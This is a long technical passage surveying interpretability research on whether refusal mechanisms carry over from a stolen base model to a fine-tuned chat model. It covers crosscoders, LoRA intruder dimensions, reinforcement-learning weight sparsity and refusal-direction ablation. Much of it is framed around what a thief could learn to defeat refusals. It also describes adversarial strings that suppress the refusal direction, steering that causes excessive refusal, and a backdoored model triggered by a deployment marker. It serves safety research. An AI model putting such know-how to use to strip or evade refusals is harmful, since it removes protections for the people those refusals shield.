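Several of the chat-specific latents concern refusal. One activates on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes about race or gender, a third on sensitive content more generally, and a fourth on harmful content in the user's message. A fifth activates after the model has refused. A question about how to build a bomb strongly activates the latent for harmful instructions but not the one for stereotypes, while a hostile remark about French people does the reverse.

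Minder and colleagues checked that two of these latents influence the chat model's output by adding their decoder vectors to its activations while it processed a request for help making cheese. With the vector for harmful instructions, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home. With the vector for stereotypes, added at five times the strength, it warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. Both replies still went on to discuss cheese-making, so neither latent controls refusal by itself, whereas the refusal direction largely does.

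For the five refusal latents, the reconstruction ratio ranged from 0.06 to 0.25. These values pass the test, but they may reflect weak traces of the same concepts in the base model, or only an overlap with other concepts that occur in the same places. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept the model learned during chat-tuning from an old one it now uses on different inputs. They examined only the middle layers of small models.

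These results suggest that a stolen base model is a poor stand-in for the served chat model partly because it lacks, or barely has, some of the latents involved in refusal.

### The opposite bias

BatchTopK corrects the tendency to make shared concepts look new, but it favors shared latents. It limits the number of active latents, which gives an advantage to those that help reconstruct both models. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model. Its total reduction of 1.2 puts it ahead of a chat-only latent that reduces the chat model's error by 1.0. When they gave each model a separate limit on active latents, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the scaling test did not increase.

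L1 crosscoders have a similar problem when the dictionary is too small. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to several unrelated things. They reproduced the effect in artificial data with known concepts. With 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, the model-specific latents were active unusually often, but with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents they were not. When capacity is scarce, a model-specific latent apparently has to combine several concepts to be worth including in the dictionary. Real models probably have many more concepts than any dictionary has latents.

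Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made model-specific latents easier to interpret by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts. They required each reserved latent to have the same decoder vector in both models and reduced its sparsity penalty. The reserved latents then captured much of what the models had in common. They tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever its prompt contained a deployment marker. About 90 per cent of the model-specific latents related to that behaviour.

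A crosscoder's count of new concepts can be too high, because the L1 penalty can make thousands of shared concepts look new, or too low, because competition for places can hide a small change entirely. An undercount matters more to a developer who has modestly updated a chat model, since the crosscoder might show no new concepts even though the update changed the model's refusals.

### Delta-Crosscoder

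*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) presents a crosscoder designed for narrow fine-tuning, which teaches a model one specific behaviour. Such training can produce small and rare changes in activations that add little to the reconstruction error, even if they greatly affect what the model does.

Their main addition is a term in the loss that depends on the difference between the two models. If a is an activation from the starting checkpoint and b the corresponding one from the fine-tuned variant, the crosscoder must also predict b − a from the difference between its two sets of decoder vectors. The extra loss is

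‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_start) z‖²

where the columns of each matrix W are one model's decoder vectors and z is the list of latent weights. An ordinary crosscoder can ignore a small difference because it barely affects the total error, but here the difference has an error term to itself.

Kassem and colleagues also reserve 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared latents and allow more of them to be active at once. The extra loss excludes them, so only the other 80 per cent can account for the difference between the models. Finally, they collect text where the models are likely to differ. For 200,000 general prompts, they take half the responses from the starting checkpoint and half from the variant, then run each prompt and its response through both models. These responses make up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

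The method was tested on ten variants deliberately given a known behaviour. Some had learned false facts, such as that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for a cake. One gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it. Another had learned to prefer cats from training on sequences of numbers. Others gave harmful answers on a range of subjects after training on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports.

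For each variant, Kassem and colleagues examined the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if adding or subtracting a latent's vector changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that activated it most strongly fitted that behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten variants, and a version with reserved shared latents succeeded on six. They report four successes for an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, but elsewhere they list five for one of its two settings. When they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, no latent stood out as specific to either, so the method does not seem to produce false differences.

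An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder missed at least half of the behaviours in this test, so finding no new latents in the medical and reasoning models is weak evidence that there are none. Kassem and colleagues did not test those models, so their results don't show that the models contained hidden changes of the same kind.

In each variant trained on bad advice, Delta-Crosscoder found one latent that controlled the harmful advice and another associated with refusal. Adding the refusal latent's vector made the model decline even harmless requests, and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful ones. Training on risky financial tips had apparently also changed the refusal mechanism, although the training was not about refusal.

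Adding the vectors to the starting checkpoint also made it endorse the false claim about ovens, give harmful advice or refuse too much, depending on the vector. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the starting checkpoint could already give harmful advice but did not normally do so. An update can therefore change behaviour substantially by changing when the model uses a direction it already has.

### Traces without a crosscoder, and dictionaries that transfer

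Researchers can also find traces of narrow fine-tuning without training a dictionary. Minder and colleagues developed the Activation Difference Lens, which examines the difference between the two models' activations. As Kassem and colleagues describe the method, an AI agent uses tools to translate these differences into words, guesses the purpose of the fine-tuning, and then questions the model to refine its guess.

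Kassem and colleagues had a language model grade, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well each method's output revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods scored about the same on false facts and harmful advice, and both scored 5 on the hidden word. The Activation Difference Lens did better on the preference for cats. The comparison is approximate because the lens's scores were the best that Minder's group had reported for each task. But two quite different methods recovered the subject of narrow fine-tuning from changes inside the model, so a change too small for an ordinary crosscoder to register can still be systematic enough for other methods to interpret.

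Ordinary sparse autoencoders also provide evidence of continuity. If fine-tuning had replaced a model's concepts, a dictionary trained on the base model should reconstruct the chat model's activations badly, but Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier tests in which such dictionaries often transferred well. The outcome depends on the model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports acceptable performance after transfer for Mistral-7B but a marked decline for the first version of Gemma 2B, although some individual latents still seemed to transfer in Gemma.

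Good transfer means that the chat model's activations are still largely combinations of the base model's concepts, though different concepts may be active on the same prompts. Refusals also make up a small part of ordinary text, so a dictionary could reconstruct them badly with little effect on its average score. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead take a dictionary trained on the model before fine-tuning and continue training it to see how its latents change.

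### How much follows from shared latents

The share of latents that two models have in common depends partly on the crosscoder used to compare them. For the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at the same layer, it was 73 per cent in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder and 85 per cent in their BatchTopK version. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reported 89 per cent for a crosscoder with 16,384 latents, using plain speaker labels instead of Gemma's own chat template. Because the share varies even for the same two models, a figure such as 99 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet does not directly measure how much fine-tuning left unchanged.

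Even a latent that counts as shared may have a different direction in each model. In the L1 crosscoder, 90 per cent of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models' decoder vectors, but in the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61 per cent did. Some of that gap must come from the training method, but a shared latent's direction in the stolen copy may still be inaccurate for the served model.

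Like high CKA scores, shared concepts do not prove that two models came from the same checkpoint. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved dictionaries between language models of different sizes by translating one model's activations into the other's space with a linear map and a constant shift. They found that small and large models represent text in very similar ways.

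The evidence suggests that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing concepts. A thief who has learned how the stolen checkpoint represents chemistry, deception or a user's intentions can probably apply much of that knowledge to a model fine-tuned from it. But the few new concepts have a large effect on behaviour, and in the Gemma comparison they include latents for refusal.

The shared encoder imposes a more basic limit. A jailbreak depends on which inputs activate a concept, but a crosscoder adds the evidence from both models before it computes a latent's weight. For example, each model might contribute 3 to a latent for harmful requests when the request is plainly worded, for a total of 6. A disguised version might produce 1 from the stolen copy and 5 from the served model. The total is still 6, so the latent's weight is the same, and its decoder vectors are fixed. The disguise has largely weakened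 the concept in the copy but not in the served model, and the only sign of this in the crosscoder would be a larger reconstruction error on that input.

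## Low-rank adapters and the shape of weight changes

The distance between two models' weights measures the size of a change but not its shape. A change of a given size may be concentrated in a few directions or spread over thousands, and it may alter nearly every weight or only some. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning method that needs little compute, limits the change to a few directions in each weight matrix it adapts.

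### How LoRA works

Full fine-tuning can adjust every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

W_tuned = W + (α/r) BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a scaling constant the developer chooses. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to its starting checkpoint when training begins.

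A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains only 65,536 (4,096 × 8 + 8 × 4,096), or about 0.4 per cent as many. Even these may be more than the task needs. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LoRA through the Lens of Parameter Redundancy* that fixing up to 60 per cent of an adapter's numbers at zero during training had little effect on accuracy in commonsense reasoning.

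Multiplying an input x by A gives r dot products, one for each row of A, and multiplying the result by B uses them to weight B's r columns. The adapter can therefore only add a combination of r fixed vectors to the layer's output, and it adds nothing if x is at right angles to every row of A. The rank limits the number of directions of the change but not its strength. It also doesn't limit how many entries of W change, because nearly all of BA's 16.8 million entries are usually nonzero.

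### Singular vectors and intruder dimensions

Any matrix can be split into a sum of simple operations. Each one measures how much of the input lies along one direction, multiplies that amount by a number, and produces an output of that size along another direction. The two directions are called singular vectors, and the number is their singular value. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The operations with the largest singular values influence the matrix's output most.

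Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. They call a singular vector of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. Suppose the largest singular value of the original matrix W is 5 and the others are much smaller. An adapter that adds a component with singular value 8 along unrelated directions will create a new strongest singular vector, roughly in the adapter's direction. If the component's singular value were 0.5, the original vectors would remain dominant and tilt only slightly.

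Shuttleworth's group found intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors of LLaMA2-7B models trained on either mathematics or code, at LoRA ranks up to 256. The mathematics model had none at rank 2,048. The group also trained RoBERTa, a smaller and older model, on six classification tasks, and it consistently had intruders at ranks up to 16. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any. Intruders appeared at every rank when the scaling constant α stayed at 8 instead of growing with the rank.

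The original output vectors of a 4,096-dimensional matrix span the whole space, so any intruder is a new mixture of them. A vector that combines them all equally has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each. An intruder in the weights therefore doesn't have to correspond to a new concept in the activations. It may write along a direction that the model already uses for some concept, since concepts don't have to line up with singular vectors. *VeFA* (2025) adds that certain reorderings can lower the cosine similarity without any loss of knowledge, and proposes defining intruders by the whole subspace that the vectors span.

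Intruders seem to damage existing skills. Across RoBERTa training runs at different learning rates, Shuttleworth and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the number of intruders and how badly the model predicted text like its original training data. For LLaMA2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was 0.59. To test whether intruders were the cause, they weakened the top intruder in each matrix. In one mathematics model, reducing it to 30 per cent of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1 per cent. Weakening original singular vectors of similar strength instead made forgetting worse.

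Even so, the LoRA models usually forgot less than the fully fine-tuned ones. There were exceptions at high learning rates and when Shuttleworth's group trained RoBERTa on six tasks in succession, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each task added intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model did. A developer who updates a model this way could move it further from a stolen checkpoint than the size of any single adapter suggests.

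### When an adapter is strong enough

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, tried to predict when intruders appear. They multiply a trained adapter by a strength s, where s = 1 is the adapter as trained. For each matrix, they predict an intruder once s exceeds

s* = θ / ((α/r) σ₁(BA))

Here σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, and θ depends only on the singular values of the original matrix. If θ is 2 and the scaled adapter's largest singular value is 4, then s* is 0.5, so the adapter is already past the threshold at its trained strength.

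For a square matrix with singular values σ_i, θ is 1 divided by the average of z/(z² − σ_i²), where z is slightly above the largest singular value. If most singular values are small, their terms are close to 1/z, so θ is close to the largest singular value. If many are close to the largest, θ is lower.

For the random matrix in the first section, with 4,096 rows and columns and overall size S, the largest singular value is about S/32 and θ is about S/64. A change concentrated along one input and one output direction can therefore create a new leading direction even if it is only slightly larger than 1.6 per cent of the matrix's size. Trained matrices are not random, so their thresholds differ.

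Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven models, and its prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82 per cent of the matrices. Using each adapter's median measured threshold for all its matrices does equally well, but requires measuring the thresholds first. Setting θ to the largest singular value gives 71 per cent, but ranks the matrices slightly better. Combining the original formula with a version that sets aside isolated large singular values raised the figure to 98 per cent. Xie and Alanwar chose that combination after seeing these results, but it also worked on six adapters that other people had trained.

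With rank-256 adapters trained using the same recipe, intruders appeared in 91 per cent of Mistral-7B's matrices, 8 to 17 per cent of the Qwen and Llama models', and none of OLMo-2's. Halving the learning rate reduced Mistral's share to 27 per cent. Whether LoRA creates intruders therefore depends heavily on the starting checkpoint and the training settings, as well as on the rank.

The same theory suggests why full fine-tuning avoids intruders. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning spread the change to each matrix over roughly 350 to 400 directions, and the strongest new direction typically reached less than 1 per cent of the threshold.

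Xie and Alanwar also compared equally large changes to different sets of weight matrices. When they applied Mistral's adapter at twice its trained strength only to the matrices they predicted to be above their thresholds, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340. An equally large change to the other matrices raised it to 39. For Qwen and Llama, perplexity differed only about 1.5-fold between the two conditions.

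A LoRA variant is therefore not automatically closer in structure to its starting checkpoint than a fully fine-tuned one. LoRA trains far fewer parameters and often preserves old skills better, but it can alter the leading directions of a weight matrix more. Neither study measured refusals, so the intruder results do not show whether LoRA changes the refusal mechanism more or less than full fine-tuning does. A thief who knew that a developer had used LoRA could infer little about how much the refusal mechanism had changed.

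### Rank-one adapters

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. The adapter adds α(a · x)b to the layer's output, which is a fixed vector scaled by one number computed from the input. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter has 8,192 trained numbers.

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed that a rank-one adapter can be enough to produce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which examines how robust the phenomenon is, uses a similar setup, training a single rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice with α set to 256.

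Because of its α, this adapter is not necessarily weak. It multiplies the product BA by 256, whereas the common rule of setting α to twice the rank would give a multiplier of 2. *An Emergent Mirage* also uses rank-32 adapters throughout the model, with α at 64, which gives a multiplier of 2.

One added direction cannot hold much knowledge about medicine, finance and the other subjects on which the model starts giving bad advice, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to give that advice. Kassem and colleagues' crosscoder results, described earlier, support this explanation. Adding one latent's vector to the starting checkpoint made it give harmful advice without any further training.

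### Adapters that add a constant vector

Some adapters have a simpler effect than their rank would suggest. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied models that act on the implications of facts scattered through their fine-tuning data. In many cases, LoRA had essentially added the same vector to the activations whatever the input. Researchers call this a steering vector because it pushes the model towards a general concept.

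A rank-one adapter shows how this can happen. If a · x is between 1.9 and 2.1 for nearly every token, the adapter adds about 2αb to nearly all of them. The formula lets the addition vary with the input, but in practice it hardly does. Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors from scratch, without an adapter, and these produced the same kind of generalisation.

The result held even for backdoors, where a model is supposed to behave differently only when a trigger appears in its input. A constant addition can produce this conditional behaviour because the rest of the network can supply the condition. Suppose a later layer changes the model's behaviour when some component exceeds 2, and this component is 1.5 for prompts with the trigger and 0 for other prompts. Adding 1 to the component for every prompt raises these values to 2.5 and 1, so only prompts with the trigger pass the threshold.

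If an adapter is not exactly constant, researchers can still look for the main direction in which it moves the activations. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is to run the model with and without the adapter, subtract the activations, and find the direction along which the differences vary most. Researchers can then add a vector along that direction to the original model to test how much of the fine-tuned behaviour it reproduces.

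Steering vectors can also improve performance on hard tasks. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), vectors trained by reinforcement learning performed almost as well as full fine-tuning on mathematics for nearly every combination of model and dataset. LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. The results fit the idea that steering amplifies abilities the model already has, but the paper treats this as a working assumption.

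An update that adds a constant vector with a component along the refusal direction would work like the shift of 0.5 in the earlier example, which made a marginal jailbreak fail. If the shift had the opposite sign, requests that the stolen copy refused could start to succeed. A thief might know the direction but not the size or sign of the shift.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

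Unlike LoRA, which limits the number of directions in an update, reinforcement learning appears to limit the number of weights that change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights were effectively unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. In their paper, "reinforcement learning" includes methods such as DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

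An update can change few entries of a weight matrix but many directions. If an update alters every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and nothing else, it changes 0.02 per cent of the entries but has a rank of 4,096, so it can alter the output for an input in any direction. The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues examined had more than 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank. LoRA updates are the opposite, usually altering nearly every entry but only a few directions.

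The weights that changed were also enough to produce the improvement. Mukherjee's group repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and the resulting models matched or beat the originals on every test the group reported. So a thief's copy may share 80 per cent of its weights with the served model and still lack everything the model gained from the update.

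The exact percentages depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee's group ignored differences of up to 0.00001, so a weight that doubled from 0.00001 to 0.00002 would count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance that scales with the weight. In its set of models, which included newer ones, 36 to 92 per cent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

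The contrast is not absolute. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists one supervised model with 60 per cent of its weights unchanged and finds that reinforcement learning changes more weights as training continues.

### Rounding

Many of these weights look unchanged because of rounding. Developers commonly run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that cannot store a change much smaller than 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.02, that limit is about 0.00008. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) used a learning rate of 0.000003. A typical single update is roughly the same size, which is about 26 times too small to change that weight.

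Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each training step, yet about 99 per cent of the rounded weights stayed the same. The training software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small updates can add up until the rounded weight changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that between 99.3 and 99.4 per cent of weights were unchanged per step in a model with 30 billion parameters. These figures are higher than those for whole training runs because they describe single steps. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the high share of unchanged weights disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

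Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding exaggerates the effect, but argue that it cannot explain where the changes occur. They compared five models trained by reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint on different data. In one layer, two runs both changed 55 to 60 per cent of the weights that either changed, compared with the 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. When they rotated some layers without altering the network's function, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. The location of the changes therefore depends partly on how the weights are arranged in the starting checkpoint. A thief who has that checkpoint could partly predict where the changes occur, though predicting what they do would be much harder.

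### Whether the main directions rotate

Zhu and colleagues also measured how far training rotates the space spanned by a matrix's strongest singular vectors. Reinforcement learning rotated it only slightly and left the singular values nearly the same, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. Versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on human preferences were as stable as the models trained on mathematics and code. This result is useful because developers often use preference training to shape refusals.

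This is compatible with the finding by Shuttleworth and colleagues that full fine-tuning, which was supervised in their experiments, preserves the original structure. A vector that turns by 30 degrees has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with its old position, so it does not count as an intruder at a threshold of 0.6. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore rotate the existing directions considerably without introducing any that are unlike all the old ones.

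Zhu's group supports the measurements with a theorem that limits the rotation to roughly the size of the update divided by the gap between neighbouring singular values. If the gap is tiny, the limit is too loose to be useful. Xie and Alanwar tested a related condition on LoRA adapters, and none of their 9,840 scans met it, because the gaps in real models were far too small. Reinforcement learning may make smaller updates than those adapters do, but the main evidence for small rotations is still the measurements.

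### Forgetting and changes in output

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change, the share of weights that changed and the rank of the gradients did not consistently predict how much a model forgot. The KL divergence between the starting and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task was a better predictor. A curve based on it explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among their language models, and 96 per cent in a small image classifier. They did not test intruder dimensions, so the result does not contradict the evidence that such dimensions cause forgetting.

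Here too, the source of the answers mattered more than the algorithm. The image classifier forgot even less after supervised training than after reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels that required the smallest change in its output. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small number of changed weights mainly to training data that resembles the model's own output. Supervised training on the model's own answers, after filtering, also left most weights unchanged.

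The security implications depend on what the update is for. If a developer uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics, the way the model refuses harmful requests may change little. If the purpose is to strengthen refusals, responding to harmful requests is the new task, and the update works only if the model answers some of them differently.

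## Refusal directions before and after fine-tuning

Researchers also compare refusal mechanisms directly, because the size and shape of a weight change show little about how a model refuses. Most of this work concerns a single direction in the residual stream. If fine-tuning doesn't change that direction, what a thief learns about refusals from a stolen checkpoint is more likely to hold for the deployed model.

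### Estimating the direction

The standard method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They run a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and record its activations at the template tokens after each instruction, where the model has read the request but has not started its reply. At each layer and token position, they average the activations over each set and subtract:

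r = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one instruction, so r mainly reflects how the two sets differ. If the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), r would be (4, 0). The direction of r shows which way the averages differ, and its length shows by how much.

This gives one candidate for every combination of layer and token position, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues then use another 32 instructions of each kind to select the candidate that best controls refusal while changing the model's other behaviour least. Two models' refusal directions may therefore come from different layers or tokens, which makes them harder to compare.

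### Testing whether the direction matters

The calculation would produce a vector even if the model made no use of it. To find out whether refusal depends on r, Arditi and colleagues change the activations and look at the effect on the output. Their first test, ablation, removes the component along r from each activation x:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. They do this at every layer and token. If refusal depends on this direction, the model should now comply with harmful requests. The opposite test adds r to the activations for harmless requests, at the layer where they estimated r. If the direction is enough to cause refusal, the model should refuse those requests.

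Both predictions held in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, ablation cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 95 to 1 per cent. Adding r to Gemma 7B's activations made it refuse to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Ablation had little effect on scores in most tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the drop in refusals was not just a result of general damage to the models.

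Refusal can depend on more than this direction. With it removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9 per cent of the harmful requests in one benchmark, but with only 22.6 per cent when the prompt included the model's default safety instructions. Qwen 7B complied with more than 70 per cent either way. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, a study of unanswerable questions about images, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) compared a refusal-related direction with a random vector of the same length. They point out that such a test can show that a direction influences refusal, but not that the unmodified model relies on it alone.

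Text can also move activations along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues studied one apparently meaningless string that makes Qwen 1.8B Chat comply when appended to a harmful request. Across 128 harmful requests, the last-token activations normally pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and they still did with a random string of the same length appended. With the adversarial string, they resembled the activations for harmless requests. This was one string in one small model, but it connects the refusal direction to text a thief could send.

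### Signs of the direction in base models

Arditi and colleagues investigated whether safety training creates the refusal direction or uses one that pretraining had already produced. They took the direction from each of four chat models and measured its cosine similarity with the corresponding base model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that the direction exists before safety training, which then repurposes it for refusal.

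This comparison shows that a base model separates harmful from harmless requests along the chat model's refusal direction. It does not show that the base model uses the direction to refuse, because it did not include ablating or adding the direction in the base models.

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that three base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests on average, compared with 90 per cent for their chat versions. Both groups refused 3 per cent of harmless requests. In the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablating the refusal direction almost eliminated refusals, and adding a direction taken from the chat model increased them. The researchers concluded that chat training had strengthened an existing mechanism in these two models.

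The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, behaved differently. Adding a refusal direction still made the base model refuse, but ablating the direction did not stop its refusals. Vicuna is a chat model that other developers trained from LLaMA 1. Ablating Vicuna's own direction removed its refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not.

The training data may explain the difference. Meta trained LLaMA 1 on web text from before the release of ChatGPT, whereas the data for the two newer models may contain ChatGPT's refusals. If so, pretraining had already exposed these "base models" to some of what chat training teaches. Google also filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data. Kissane and colleagues could not rule out that the difference arises because LLaMA 1 is less capable.

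Contamination cannot explain every refusal. According to a reply in the post's discussion, Pythia 12B, a base model trained on an older public dataset, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful AI assistant, although many of these refusals were statements that it was unable to help, with no objection to the request. A base model may therefore refuse partly because it predicts how the assistant in the text would respond.

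### The base model's direction in a chat model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested the reverse transfer, from base models to fine-tuned ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, they describe the cosine similarity between the base model's refusal direction and those of two fine-tuned models as "very low". They ablated each direction on 100 harmful requests and added it on 100 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of requests that each fine-tuned model refused.

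| Fine-tuned model | Harmful, no change | Harmful, own direction ablated | Harmful, base direction ablated | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 99 | 79 | 99 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 98 | 0 | 87 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 68 | 27 |

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma, the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect. Estimating that direction from a stolen base model would therefore have revealed little about how the chat model refuses.

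Du and colleagues also count Qwen as a model where the base model's refusal direction failed to transfer, but ablating that direction removed most of Qwen's refusals. Adding it worked less well. In the supervised Llama model, adding the base direction caused refusals, but ablating it had no effect. The evidence that the refusal direction did not survive fine-tuning is therefore strong for two of these four models and mixed for the other two.

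Some of the mismatch in Llama may come from how the directions were measured. Du and colleagues selected the most effective token position for each model, which was the fourth from last in the base model and the last in Instruct. The models also used different prompt templates, so these positions held different tokens. For Qwen, where ablation transferred best, the layer, position and template were the same in both versions. But the layer and position also matched in Gemma, where transfer failed, so differences in measurement cannot be the full explanation.

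Unlike the refusal direction, a truthfulness direction transferred easily from the base model to the chat model. Du and colleagues estimated this direction by subtracting average activations for false statements from those for true ones. Classifiers built from the base model's direction were about as accurate on Llama Instruct's activations as those built from Instruct's own, differing by less than 4 percentage points on each of six datasets. Adding or subtracting the base direction also changed Instruct's true-or-false answers about as effectively as its own direction did. Chat training evidently preserves some directions well enough for interventions to transfer, so the refusal direction's failure to transfer is not inevitable.

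### How transfer can work in only one direction

For Gemma, the chat model's direction controls refusal in the base model, but the base model's direction barely affects refusal in the chat model. Both results can hold even if the base model's mechanism survives chat training.

Suppose refusal depends on the sum of two components, u and w, which lie at right angles. In the base model, a harmful request gives (u, w) = (3, 0), and the model refuses if the sum exceeds 2. Chat training makes the same request give (4, 4) and raises the threshold to 3.5. Harmless requests give (0, 0) in both models. The estimated refusal directions are then (3, 0) for the base model and (4, 4) for the chat model, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. The interventions give:

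- **Chat direction ablated in the base model:** the harmful request changes from (3, 0) to (1.5, −1.5). The sum is 0, so the model complies.
- **Chat direction added in the base model:** a harmless request changes to (4, 4). The sum is 8, so the model refuses.
- **Base direction ablated in the chat model:** the harmful request changes from (4, 4) to (0, 4). The sum is 4, so the model still refuses.
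- **Base direction added in the chat model:** a harmless request changes to (3, 0). The sum is 3, so the model still answers.

Chat training kept the old component here and added a second one. The base direction fails in the chat model because it is no longer enough by itself. It would also fail if training had replaced the old mechanism entirely, so the experiments on Gemma do not distinguish the two cases.

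A similar calculation shows that the low cosine similarity in Llama 3.1 is compatible with the finding that base models separate harmful from harmless requests along the chat model's direction. At a given layer and token, the component of the base model's r along the chat direction equals the gap between the average harmful and average harmless activations along that direction. If this gap is 2 and the base model's r has a length of 20, the cosine similarity is 2/20, or 0.1, because most of the difference between the base model's average activations lies in other directions. The two kinds of request may still be easy to tell apart along the chat direction.

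### Harmfulness and refusal

The estimation method also measures different things in the two models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuses 98 per cent of the harmful requests, so its r combines the harmfulness of a request with whatever leads the model to refuse it. The base model refuses only 21 per cent, so its r must come mostly from the content and style of the requests, and much less from refusal. The two directions could therefore differ even if both models represented harmfulness in the same way.

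Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their refusal direction might represent "harm" or "danger", but results with adversarial strings give some reason to separate these concepts from refusal. Zou and others, in an earlier study that they cite, found that such strings hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues found that their string strongly suppressed the refusal direction. If both results are right, an attack can stop a model from refusing a request that it still represents as harmful.

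To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts prompts into all four combinations. The usual comparison, between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, gave a very stable direction, with estimates from 100 small random samples having an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the estimate from the full data. Refusals of harmless requests lay along a different, less stable direction. This suggests that the standard refusal direction mainly reflects the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, and is not a general direction for refusing.

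According to the same paper, these differences do not show up under steering. Adding distinct refusal-related directions to the activations changes behaviour in much the same way, so a successful addition test does not establish what a direction represents.

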